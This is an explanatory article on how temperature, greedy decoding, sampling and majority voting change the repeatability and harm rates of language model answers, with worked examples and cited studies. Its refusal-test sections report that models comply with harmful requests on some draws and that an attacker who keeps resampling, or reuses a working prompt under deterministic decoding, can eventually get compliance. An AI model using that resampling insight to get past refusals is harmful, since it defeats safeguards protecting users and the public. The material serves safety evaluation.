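# Decoding choices and the reliability of language model answers when the stakes are high

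## What can a decoding rule change about an answer, and what can it not change?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Other software uses these probabilities to produce the answer a person reads, and the procedure it follows is called the decoding rule. Many decoding rules involve chance, so the same question typed twice can get two different answers. This matters a good deal when someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, or whether a tenant can still appeal an eviction, and then acts on whichever answer came up.

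An operator can reduce the randomness in a model's answers without retraining it, either by sharpening the probabilities or by drawing several answers and choosing among them. Both methods make answers more repeatable, but neither guarantees that they are correct.

### From scores to one answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes the basic loop for generating text. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. The loop ends when the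 rule picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

Sampling temperature, written T, enters just before the softmax. The software divides every score by T, so that the probability of token i becomes

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities alone. Lower values stretch the gaps between scores and sharpen the distribution; higher values shrink the gaps and flatten it.

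Suppose a person taking a blood thinner asks whether it is safe to add ibuprofen, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. Suppose also that only three tokens can begin the answer, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Opening token | Score | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | 96.4% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| "Sometimes" | 1 | 3.4% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| "Yes" | 0 | 0.1% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

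Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 cuts the dangerous "Yes" from one answer in eleven to about one in 800. But if the scores of "Yes" and "No" were swapped, as they might be in a model that had learned the wrong lesson from its training text, the same change would raise "Yes" from 66.5% to 96.4%. Dividing all the scores by one number never changes which token ranks first, a point that *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) relies on in its analysis. A lower temperature therefore makes the top-ranked token more likely, whether or not it is the right answer.

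Greedy decoding, or "temperature zero", always takes the most probable next token, so its output doesn't show how close the alternatives were. In Sun and Zhang's illustration, a model choosing between two diaper brands changes its greedy answer when one brand's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but not when it rises from 0.01 to 0.49.

Sampling, by contrast, draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems first cut off the least likely tokens, for instance by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold (nucleus sampling). *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which presents a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, points out that this set usually still contains more than one token at a temperature of 0.3, so some variation remains. Even temperature zero does not quite guarantee repeatability on a commercial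 service. According to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), small differences between runs can arise because servers process many requests in one batch and because some models route each token through only a few of their sub-networks.

*The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching guide, compares a model's answers at different temperatures. When asked three times for an unconventional cat name at temperature 0.2, the model suggested a version of "Sir Whiskerflame" every time. At 1.4, its suggestions included "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax". When asked where the Japanese name Kannon comes from, the model got the core etymology right at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4, though one answer at 1.4 garbled the Sanskrit script. A few samples prove little, but the guide is right that temperature changes how the software samples from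 what the model has learned without changing what it has learned.

A real answer runs to hundreds of tokens, and choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely answer. Suppose the ibuprofen answer opens with "Usually" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Usually", the model calls the combination safe in 55% of cases and warns against it in 45%. After "No", it always warns. Greedy decoding picks "Usually" and then "safe", even though 67% of complete samples end in a warning (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45).

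Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, ran four models on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At temperature zero, with outside sources of randomness removed, a model answered each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. As temperature rose, nearly all the success rates followed one of two patterns. Some started at 100% and fell steadily. Others started at 0%, rose to a peak at some best temperature, and then fell. A common type of question in the second group was fairly easy and had a best temperature just above zero, where a little randomness was enough to move the model away from a wrong greedy answer.

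Two other rules avoid the token-by-token problem by sampling several complete answers to a question and choosing among them. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the answer with the lowest expected loss, measured against the others.

### What "reliable" runs together

Someone who calls a model reliable could mean at least four things, and a change of decoding rule can push them in different directions.

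One meaning of reliability is a low average harm rate. The harm rate of a question is the probability that a sampled answer to it is harmful, or the share of answers that would be harmful if the model were given the same prompt many times. The average over the questions people ask is the harm that a typical user faces. Another meaning is low variation between runs. A simple measure of this is the flip rate, the share of questions on which repeated runs do not all give the same kind of answer. A third is calibration, the match between confidence and how often answers are correct. A fourth is helpfulness, whether the answer is of any use to the person who asked. A chatbot that declined every question would have a flip rate of zero and, ignoring the harm of going without an answer, a harm rate of zero, but it would not help anyone.

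Variation between runs can be nearly unrelated to average error. In the physics-marking study, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 student-style responses at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the prompt affected its average error far more than the temperature did. Without a reference solution, its average fractional error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 across the three temperatures. At every temperature, the error fell to about 0.11 with a solution in the prompt and rose to about 0.36 with a false solution.

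Variation is not purely a defect either. Output diversity within one question is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. Output diversity across users is how much the answers vary between people who ask similar questions in their own words. An operator can have little of one and a lot of the other. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) measured how often people and models keep their answer when a question about values is reworded without changing its meaning. People kept their answer about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. On questions like these, models already vary less than people do before anyone changes the decoding rule.

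### Splitting the variance

A little algebra shows how much of this a decoding rule can reach. Let Y be 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let p be the harm rate of the question, which differs from question to question. The variance of Y, over both the choice of question and the draw of the answer, then splits exactly in two:

Var(Y) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1−p)] is the run-to-run variance. Questions with p near one half contribute the most to it, and it is zero when every question has a harm rate of exactly 0 or 1. The term Var(p) is the variance between questions, since some are more dangerous than others for this model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same identity for benchmark scores and calls the two terms prediction variance and data variance. A decoding rule can remove the run-to-run variance completely, but the variance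 between questions will remain and may well increase.

A model might have a harm rate of 2% on 90 of 100 questions and 60% on the other ten. If the system samples one answer to each question, the 90 yield 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 harmful answers on average and the ten yield 10 × 0.6 = 6, for an overall harm rate of 7.8%. The run-to-run part of the variance is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.042. The between-question part is 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.078)² + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.078)² = 0.030.

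A rule that always returned the likelier outcome for each question would remove the 1.8 harmful answers on the 90 questions, where the harmless answer is likelier. On the other ten, the harmful answer is likelier and would appear every time, raising harm to 10%. The run-to-run variation would disappear, and the between-question part would triple to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. No deployed rule can do exactly this, since it would have to know which answers are harmful, but voting over many samples comes close when the harmful answers all agree with one another and so do the harmless ones.

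| Rule | Harm from the 90 | Harm from the ten | Harm per 100 answers | E[p(1−p)] | Var(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample each time | 1.8 | 6 | 7.8 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| One sample, then repeated forever | 1.8 | 6 | 7.8 | 0 | about 0.07 |
| Always the likelier outcome | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.090 |

In the middle row, an operator draws one answer per question, stores it, and serves it to everybody from then on. Fixing the random seed has much the same effect. The same question would always get the same answer, but averaged over the initial draws, the answers would be exactly as harmful as before. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total variance depends only on the average, so if the average stays the same, any decrease in variance between runs is matched by an equal increase in variance between questions.

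Wang notes that averaging over many samples and fixing the seed reduce the noise in test scores without changing the mean score, while lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote changes the mean. Averaging works for an evaluator who wants a score, but it doesn't help a patient who needs one answer. Wang also measured prediction noise and data noise in the differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was the larger component at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was similar at both.

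Flip rates depend on the number of runs. With a fresh sample each time, two runs through the 100 questions would disagree on about 8 of them, while ten runs would show at least one disagreement on about 26. The model is the same in both cases, so a flip rate means little without the number of runs.

Whether the rule reduces harm depends on the mix of questions. In the example, it prevents 1.8 harmful answers on the 90 questions but adds 4 on the ten bad ones. If only four of the hundred questions were bad, the rule would do slightly better than sampling, with 4% harmful answers rather than 4.3%. The average also doesn't show who is harmed. If a thousand people ask one of the ten bad questions, sampling gives about 600 of them a harmful answer and the rule gives one to all of them. If they ask one of the 90, the rule prevents about 20 harmful answers.

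The two groups of questions correspond to two kinds of error. A sampling error is a wrong answer that the model gives on some draws although its usual answer is right, like the 2% of harmful answers on the 90 questions. Drawing again can correct it. A systematic error is a wrong answer that is the model's usual answer, like the 60% on the ten, so more samples repeat it. The other 40% of answers on those ten were harmless only by chance, and a more consistent decoding rule removes them. A user who asked several times would then no longer see the answers disagree, which could have warned them of the error.

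*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) makes a similar but stricter distinction. It counts an error as self-consistent only if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. A question with a 60% chance of one particular wrong answer would pass that test about once in 2,000 attempts (0.6 to the fifteenth power), so the label covers only the most consistent of the errors that count as systematic here.

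*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that consistency and mistakes can also go together across models. Models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after adjustment for medical knowledge as measured by benchmark scores. However, the study measured consistency between prompts, not between repeated draws, and within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on it. The result therefore cannot show that making one model more repeatable would make it worse, but it is a reason not to choose a medical model on consistency alone.

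### Easy questions, asked again and again

All this has not yet faded as models have improved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 elementary questions about text and images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. When success on any of the tries was enough, the same five scored 100%.

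According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a family counts under the strict measure only if the model answers all four variants correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in total. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and every try were independent, it would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The leading models did far better than that, so their errors are concentrated in certain families, and most others have none. The errors in the example above are similarly concentrated in ten bad questions.

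These figures do not apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. The questions are not trivial for people either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. But small error rates add up when a system works in steps. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) makes this point about models that act without supervision. If each step has a 97% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at the 23rd step.

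Close variants of a prompt also add variation that doesn't come from sampling. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) further divides the random part of the variance into item, prompt variant, and replication. Greedy decoding removes the variation between replications by giving each wording a fixed answer, but the answers to two wordings can still contradict each other.

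Lowering the temperature has the same limit. When *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) compared temperatures of 1 and 0.2, the models' own uncertainty fell in every case at the lower temperature, most of all in the smaller models, but the larger Llama and Gemma models still appeared more sensitive to surface wording. Two patients with the same drugs and the same worry rarely phrase their question identically, so a system at temperature zero could tell one "No" and the other "Yes", and give each the same answer every time they repeated their question.

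## Does a lower temperature make harmful answers rarer, or only more repeatable?

In nearly every experiment, lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more repeatable. There is much less evidence that it makes harmful answers rarer. Some models comply with slightly fewer dangerous requests at low temperatures, others behave about the same, and one model failed more often at temperature zero than at 0.8.

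Most of this evidence comes from refusal tests, in which researchers send a model requests it should decline, such as a request for help breaking into a computer, and count how often it complies. Complying with such a request is a different kind of harm from giving a wrong answer about ibuprofen, because refusing depends mostly on safety training, while giving correct drug advice depends mostly on knowledge. But in both cases the question has a harm rate, and temperature affects that rate in the same way.

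### Refusals that flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four openly available models. Each model got each request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

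The table gives the flip rate at each temperature, going by the labels of the five answers.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average over the four models rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. About half of that rise comes between 0 and 0.3, so a low but nonzero temperature still leaves a good deal of variation.

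Larsen also computed a Safety Stability Index for each request:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

Here N is the number of answers to the request, and each n is the number of those answers that got a particular label. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. When the index was computed separately at each temperature, its average fell from 0.977 at zero to 0.942 at 1. That drop looks small next to the rise in flip rates because one odd answer among five lowers the index only from 1 to 0.8 but counts as a full flip. Most requests also got the same label every time, which keeps the average high.

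The index does not depend on which label is most common. A request scores 1 whether the model refuses it all 20 times or fulfils it all 20 times. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Across all four temperatures it was about 6%, based on the label counts Larsen reports.

Larsen suggests that some answers at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to help anyone. The judge had no label for gibberish, so it had to give garbled answers one of its three labels. If this happened, the models were not safer at temperature 1 in any useful sense. But the results don't show that the models were safer at low temperatures either. They support Larsen's recommendation of low temperatures for safety-critical systems only on grounds of stability.

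Compliance was also heavily concentrated, with only 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs (four models, 876 requests) producing any full compliance. Within those 454, the models complied nearly half the time, and Larsen estimates that someone who kept asking would typically need two attempts. These are the pairs in which a lower temperature could make compliance either more or less likely.

Many of the unstable requests were not the most dangerous ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable. On 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword after the fact, so the groups are rough, but it makes sense that a model's answers would vary most where it is hard to tell acceptable from harmful.

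The labels are not fully reliable. When a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers of two of the models, it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, because most answers were plain refusals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting partial answers as refusals cuts the average flip rate over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%. The models are also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are as inconsistent.

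### Steadier answers with the same average harm

Lowering the temperature can make a model switch less often between refusing and complying with the same request, without changing its average compliance rate. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model never complies with 70 of 100 harmful requests, complies with another 15 30% of the time, and complies with the last 15 70% of the time. Suppose also that its first token determines whether it refuses or complies. Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the scores of the refusing and complying tokens, which squares the odds. Odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 49, so 30% falls to 15.5% and 70% rises to 84.5%, which leaves the average across all 100 requests at 15%.

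| Temperature | Compliance on the 15 that lean to refusal | Compliance on the 15 that lean to compliance | Average over all 100 | Requests that flip in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 15% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15% | 17 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0 |

The balance between the two groups is artificial. Whether a lower temperature reduces harm depends on the mix of questions, and we can't infer that mix from the change in flip rate.

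Prasad and Pal (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families at six temperatures and three levels of numerical precision, and used six other models to judge the roughly 322,000 responses. At temperature 1, decision instability reached a maximum of 53.0% among vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeeded) changed only modestly.

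Prasad and Pal also tested whether temperature makes a compressed model more dangerous, and found that compression and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Operators often compress a model by storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. Storing them in 4 bits left attack success the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest increase was in the weakest model, SmolLM3-3B, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

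Average harm depends on temperature in some models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 after further training on new data. The models based on Llama always had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on those based on Mistral. An operator therefore can't assume that a result for one model family applies to another.

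In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent models the same prompt many times under settings such as a raised temperature and estimated the probability that a single answer fails. In a first round with a small Google model, Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 therefore removed a little over a quarter of the failures.

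Broadwater did not find even that modest result again in the main round, which tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3N E4B, on about 90 new prompts from 18 categories of risk. Failure rates in three of the models stayed roughly flat between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. The fourth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, failed less often as the temperature rose, with its failure rate falling from about 8% to about 3%.

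Most of the five-point drop in GPT-OSS 20B's failures at a higher temperature must have come from fewer garbled answers, because Broadwater counts any answer that is not both safe and coherent as a failure. At temperature zero, 6.1% of the model's answers were gibberish, while harmful answers and failures to refuse together made up only 1.7%. Eliminating all of those would account for less than half of the drop. An unreadable answer is useless to a patient, but it is much less dangerous than a fluent wrong one. Greedy decoding often produces degenerate, repetitive text, a long-known fault that was one of the original arguments for nucleus sampling.

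The definition of failure also changes how the models compare. At temperature zero, Gemma 3N E4B failed about two and a half times as often as GPT-OSS 20B under the broad definition, and more than eleven times as often when Broadwater left out gibberish. An operator who knows only that a model "fails" 8% of the time cannot tell which problem a new temperature would need to fix.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, reports that failure estimates stabilize only after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. It also describes failures as more common at higher temperatures in the four-model comparison, which conflicts with the flat results above. The flat results seem more trustworthy because each temperature was tested on the same prompts with the same number of trials.

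The companion paper argues that testing with few samples underestimates risk. This is true of the number of prompts that can ever fail, but not of the average failure rate, for which one random answer per prompt gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate. A prompt that fails one time in 20 will usually produce no failures in three tries.

### Temperature and average correctness

Studies of correctness have found similar results. In 2024, Renze and Guven found no statistically significant difference in how well language models solved problems at temperatures between 0 and 1. Those models are long out of date, but newer results are consistent with this finding. In the 2026 physics-marking study, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 changed DeepSeek-V3.2's average error by little more than a hundredth.

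Orly and colleagues found that raising the temperature from zero lowers the success rate on some questions and raises it on others, so the average change over many questions can be near zero. The temperature may still matter a great deal to someone who asks just one of those questions.

Much larger gains are possible when the decoding rule can draw on outside information. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, intervened in how models choose their next token while they wrote long factual answers. A stronger model, called the oracle, computed its own probabilities at every step. For each candidate token x, the disagreement between the two models is

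δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O is the oracle's. If the model gives a wrong birth year a probability of 40% and the oracle gives it 2%, δ is the logarithm of 20, or about 3. The average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, measures how far apart the two models are overall. Its variance measures how unevenly they disagree across the candidates. Chakrabarti calls this variance decoding risk, because when it is high, a random draw can land on a token that the oracle considers very unlikely.

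Wherever the disagreement crossed a threshold, the software adjusted the model's probabilities. It made tokens with unusual values of δ less likely, which reduced the variance of δ, but kept the average the same. The model then finished its answer, and Chakrabarti checked the later claims against the web. The share of unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. Since the model's weights had not changed and the adjustment could only reweight tokens that already had some probability, better continuations must already have been available.

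However, finding them required the oracle, and anyone who can run a stronger model at every step could usually have that model answer the question instead. Adjusting the temperature can't replace the oracle, because temperature rescales the model's own scores, while δ also depends on the oracle's probabilities.

The model's uncertainty is a poor guide too. When a fabrication began, it spiked and then halved within one token, while the disagreement with the oracle took three to five tokens to halve. The range of 35% to 74% comes from the best setting Chakrabarti found for each model, so it is better read as an upper limit on what an operator without an oracle could gain by removing this kind of risk.

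### Why temperature zero still varies

Larsen's five runs at temperature zero should have produced identical answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text, character for character, on 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. Some of the changes in label between runs came from the judge, Claude, which on nine requests gave different labels to five identical answers from Qwen 2.5. The rest of the variation comes from rounding, because computers can get slightly different sums when they add the same numbers in a different order.

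A computer stores these numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

Every score that a language model computes comes from very long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) often split a sum into pieces, add up each piece separately and then combine the results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a GPU gets exactly the same result each time when it repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times. This means that a common explanation, that the order in which the pieces are combined varies with which part of the chip finishes first, is mostly wrong.

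A server processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on the batch size. The same question can therefore have its numbers added in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet, and the user has no way of seeing this.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't matter, except when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the next ingredient is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. A rounding difference can put "butter" ahead. Greedy decoding then picks it, and the rest of the recipe has to fit that choice.

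Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then split over Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this split did no harm. But if "No" and "Usually" were nearly tied in an answer about a drug, the same kind of split could change the advice.

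At temperature zero, rounding differences can change which token a model picks, but only when the top tokens are almost equally probable. They will practically never produce a token with a probability of 1%, which sampling at temperature 1 produces about once in a hundred draws. Running a model many times at temperature zero is therefore a poor way to look for its rare answers.

The company fixed this by rewriting the small GPU programs, called kernels, that carry out the additions. The new kernels are batch-invariant, which means they add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of how many other requests the server is handling. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42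 after an improvement to one of the kernels.

Later measurements suggest that the slowdown can be greater on a busy server. According to *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant kernels can more than double the delay before users get their answers and cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer. The server had to run the whole batch on the slower kernels, and its output fell by 56%. Making answers to a few important questions exactly repeatable would therefore slow down everybody else's as well.

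*CoRun* proposes a more efficient way to make answers repeatable. Most kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. The system therefore processes each prompt on its own and pads batches to a fixed size when it generates answers. In the paper's tests, this approach produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.

Answers can also diverge when a server handles only one request at a time. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), this could happen when the server reused stored work from an earlier prompt with the same opening, because reuse changes how many tokens the server computes in one pass.

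The choice of serving software also matters. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on a set of school-level maths problems in four software packages. One small DeepSeek model scored 78.6% in two packages and 74.1% in another, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores differed by only 0.2 points. For the DeepSeek model, then, updating the serving software could change more answers than changing the temperature would.

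Someone who uses a hosted model controls none of this. Joshi and colleagues note that in its 2024 documentation, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" results for identical requests, even with a fixed seed, and gave developers a code that changes when the underlying system does. Developers can use that code to check whether the system has changed since it gave a piece of advice last month, but they have no way to restore the earlier version.

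### What a greedy test misses

If an operator serves answers at temperature zero, a test at temperature zero measures what users will get, apart from this rounding noise. The test can mislead when users get sampled answers or can regenerate an answer, because the greedy answer may be safe even though a small share of sampled answers would be harmful.

Let ε be the harm rate of a question. One sampled answer is harmless with probability 1 − ε, and k independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − ε)^k. The probability of at least one harmful answer among the k is therefore

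r_k = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.01 and k = 16, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. A greedy test would record zero risk for the same question.

| Harm rate of one answer | 1 answer | 8 answers | 16 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 27.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 80.6% |

This calculation is right for an attacker who keeps asking until the model complies, since one success is enough. It also applies when 16 people each ask the same question once and any one of them could be badly hurt. For a single person who asks once and acts on the answer, the risk is just ε.

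Joshi and colleagues use the formula in a much broader case against deterministic inference. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and that an operator who reduces it to one answer per question hides its uncertainty, its rare failures and some of its abilities. They reject the view, which they attribute to Thinking Machines Lab, that variation between answers to identical requests is a bug to fix. Instead, they want operators to be able to rely on the frequencies of different answers staying the same, and on the meaning of the answers staying the same when the wording changes.

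Joshi and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 6% of attack prompts with greedy decoding. When they sampled eight answers per prompt, at least one was harmful for 32% of prompts. The figures were 3% and 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and 60% and 75% for Phi-2, a weaker model. The researchers conclude that greedy decoding hides the largest share of risk in the models that look safest under it.

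These numbers are weak evidence. The table's caption describes them as results from "simulations", although the surrounding text describes tests on real models. The comparison is also between eight sampled answers and one greedy answer. If 32% of prompts yield at least one harmful answer in eight, the average harm rate of a single sampled answer could be as low as 4.7%, if every prompt is equally risky, or as high as 32%, if about a third of the prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. At the low end, sampling once would be slightly safer than greedy decoding. The figures therefore show that repeated attempts are dangerous, but not whether a single greedy answer is safer than a single sampled one.

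*Stochastic CHAOS* also conflates the choice of decoding rule with the reproducibility of the computation, though its opening pages distinguish them. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of additions but don't change the temperature. A server that uses them can still sample at temperature 1, and if it records the seed, it can reproduce the sample later. Thinking Machines Lab itself used the kernels for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own sampled answers. Most of the paper's evidence is therefore against greedy decoding, and hardly any of it is against making computations repeatable.

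Joshi and colleagues accept that some uses need exact repeatability, such as software testing and investigating past behaviour. The second use matters a good deal when stakes are high. If a patient is harmed after following a chatbot's advice, an investigator will want to know what output the system produced and whether it would produce it again.

Their argument about testing is stronger. An operator who tests only the greedy answer to one wording learns very little about how the model will answer other wordings. Joshi and colleagues report that models which seem perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when someone rephrases the prompts. They also point out that determinism helps an attacker who has found a prompt that works, because the prompt will keep working. Harmful answers do no damage if they never reach a user, but even an operator who serves only greedy answers has reason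 to test with many samples and many wordings. If a question has a harm rate of 40%, a small change of phrasing could easily turn the greedy answer harmful.

The claim about hidden abilities rests on questions that a model gets wrong with greedy decoding but right in at least one sampled answer. Joshi and colleagues count a question as solved if any of the samples is correct. By that measure, taking several samples raised accuracy on three sets of maths and common-sense questions by 3 to 12 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 5 to 22 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1. But a user who gets 16 different answers, one of them right, still has to work out which one it is.

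## When does majority voting correct errors, and when does it entrench them?

Majority voting returns a model's most common answer more often than a single sample would. If that answer is right, voting corrects sampling errors, but if it is wrong, voting entrenches a systematic error.

The software first sends the model the same question N times at a temperature above zero, often around 0.7, so that the answers can differ. It extracts the final answer from each response, such as a number or the letter of an option, and ignores the reasoning that led to it. Then it counts. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, write the rule as

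A_final = argmax_A Σᵢ 1(Aᵢ = A)

where Aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and the term 1(Aᵢ = A) is 1 if that answer matches A and 0 if it does not. The software has to be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for "42" or "option C" and hard for a paragraph of advice.

### The chance that a vote is wrong

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is wrong with probability p. A particular sequence of N samples with exactly k wrong ones has probability pᵏ(1−p)^(N−k), and there are C(N, k) such sequences, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. If N is odd, the vote is wrong when more than half of the samples are wrong, so

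P(vote wrong) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ(1−p)^(N−k), summed over k from (N+1)/2 to N

If five independent samples each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that most of them are wrong is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%. If each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the same formula gives 68%. With fifteen samples, the majority's chance of error falls to 0.003% in the first case and rises to 79% in the second.

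Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out what each extra pair of samples does. Going from 2n+1 samples to 2n+3 changes the chance of a wrong vote by

C(2n+1, n+1) × [p(1−p)]^(n+1) × (2p−1)

The last factor determines whether voting lowers the error, as it does when p is below one half, or raises it, as it does when p is above. The middle factor determines how long the error keeps changing as samples are added. It shrinks very fast when p is near 0 or 1 and slowly when p is near one half. If the software breaks ties at random, an even number of samples, such as four, is no better than the odd number below it.

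In the earlier example of 100 questions, the harm rate was 2% on 90 of them and 60% on the other ten. If every question has one harmful and one harmless answer, voting has this effect:

| Samples per question | Harm from the 90 | Harm from the ten | Harm per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 6.00 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 6.48 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 6.83 | 6.8 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 7.87 | 7.9 |
| Very many | 0 | 10 | 10 |

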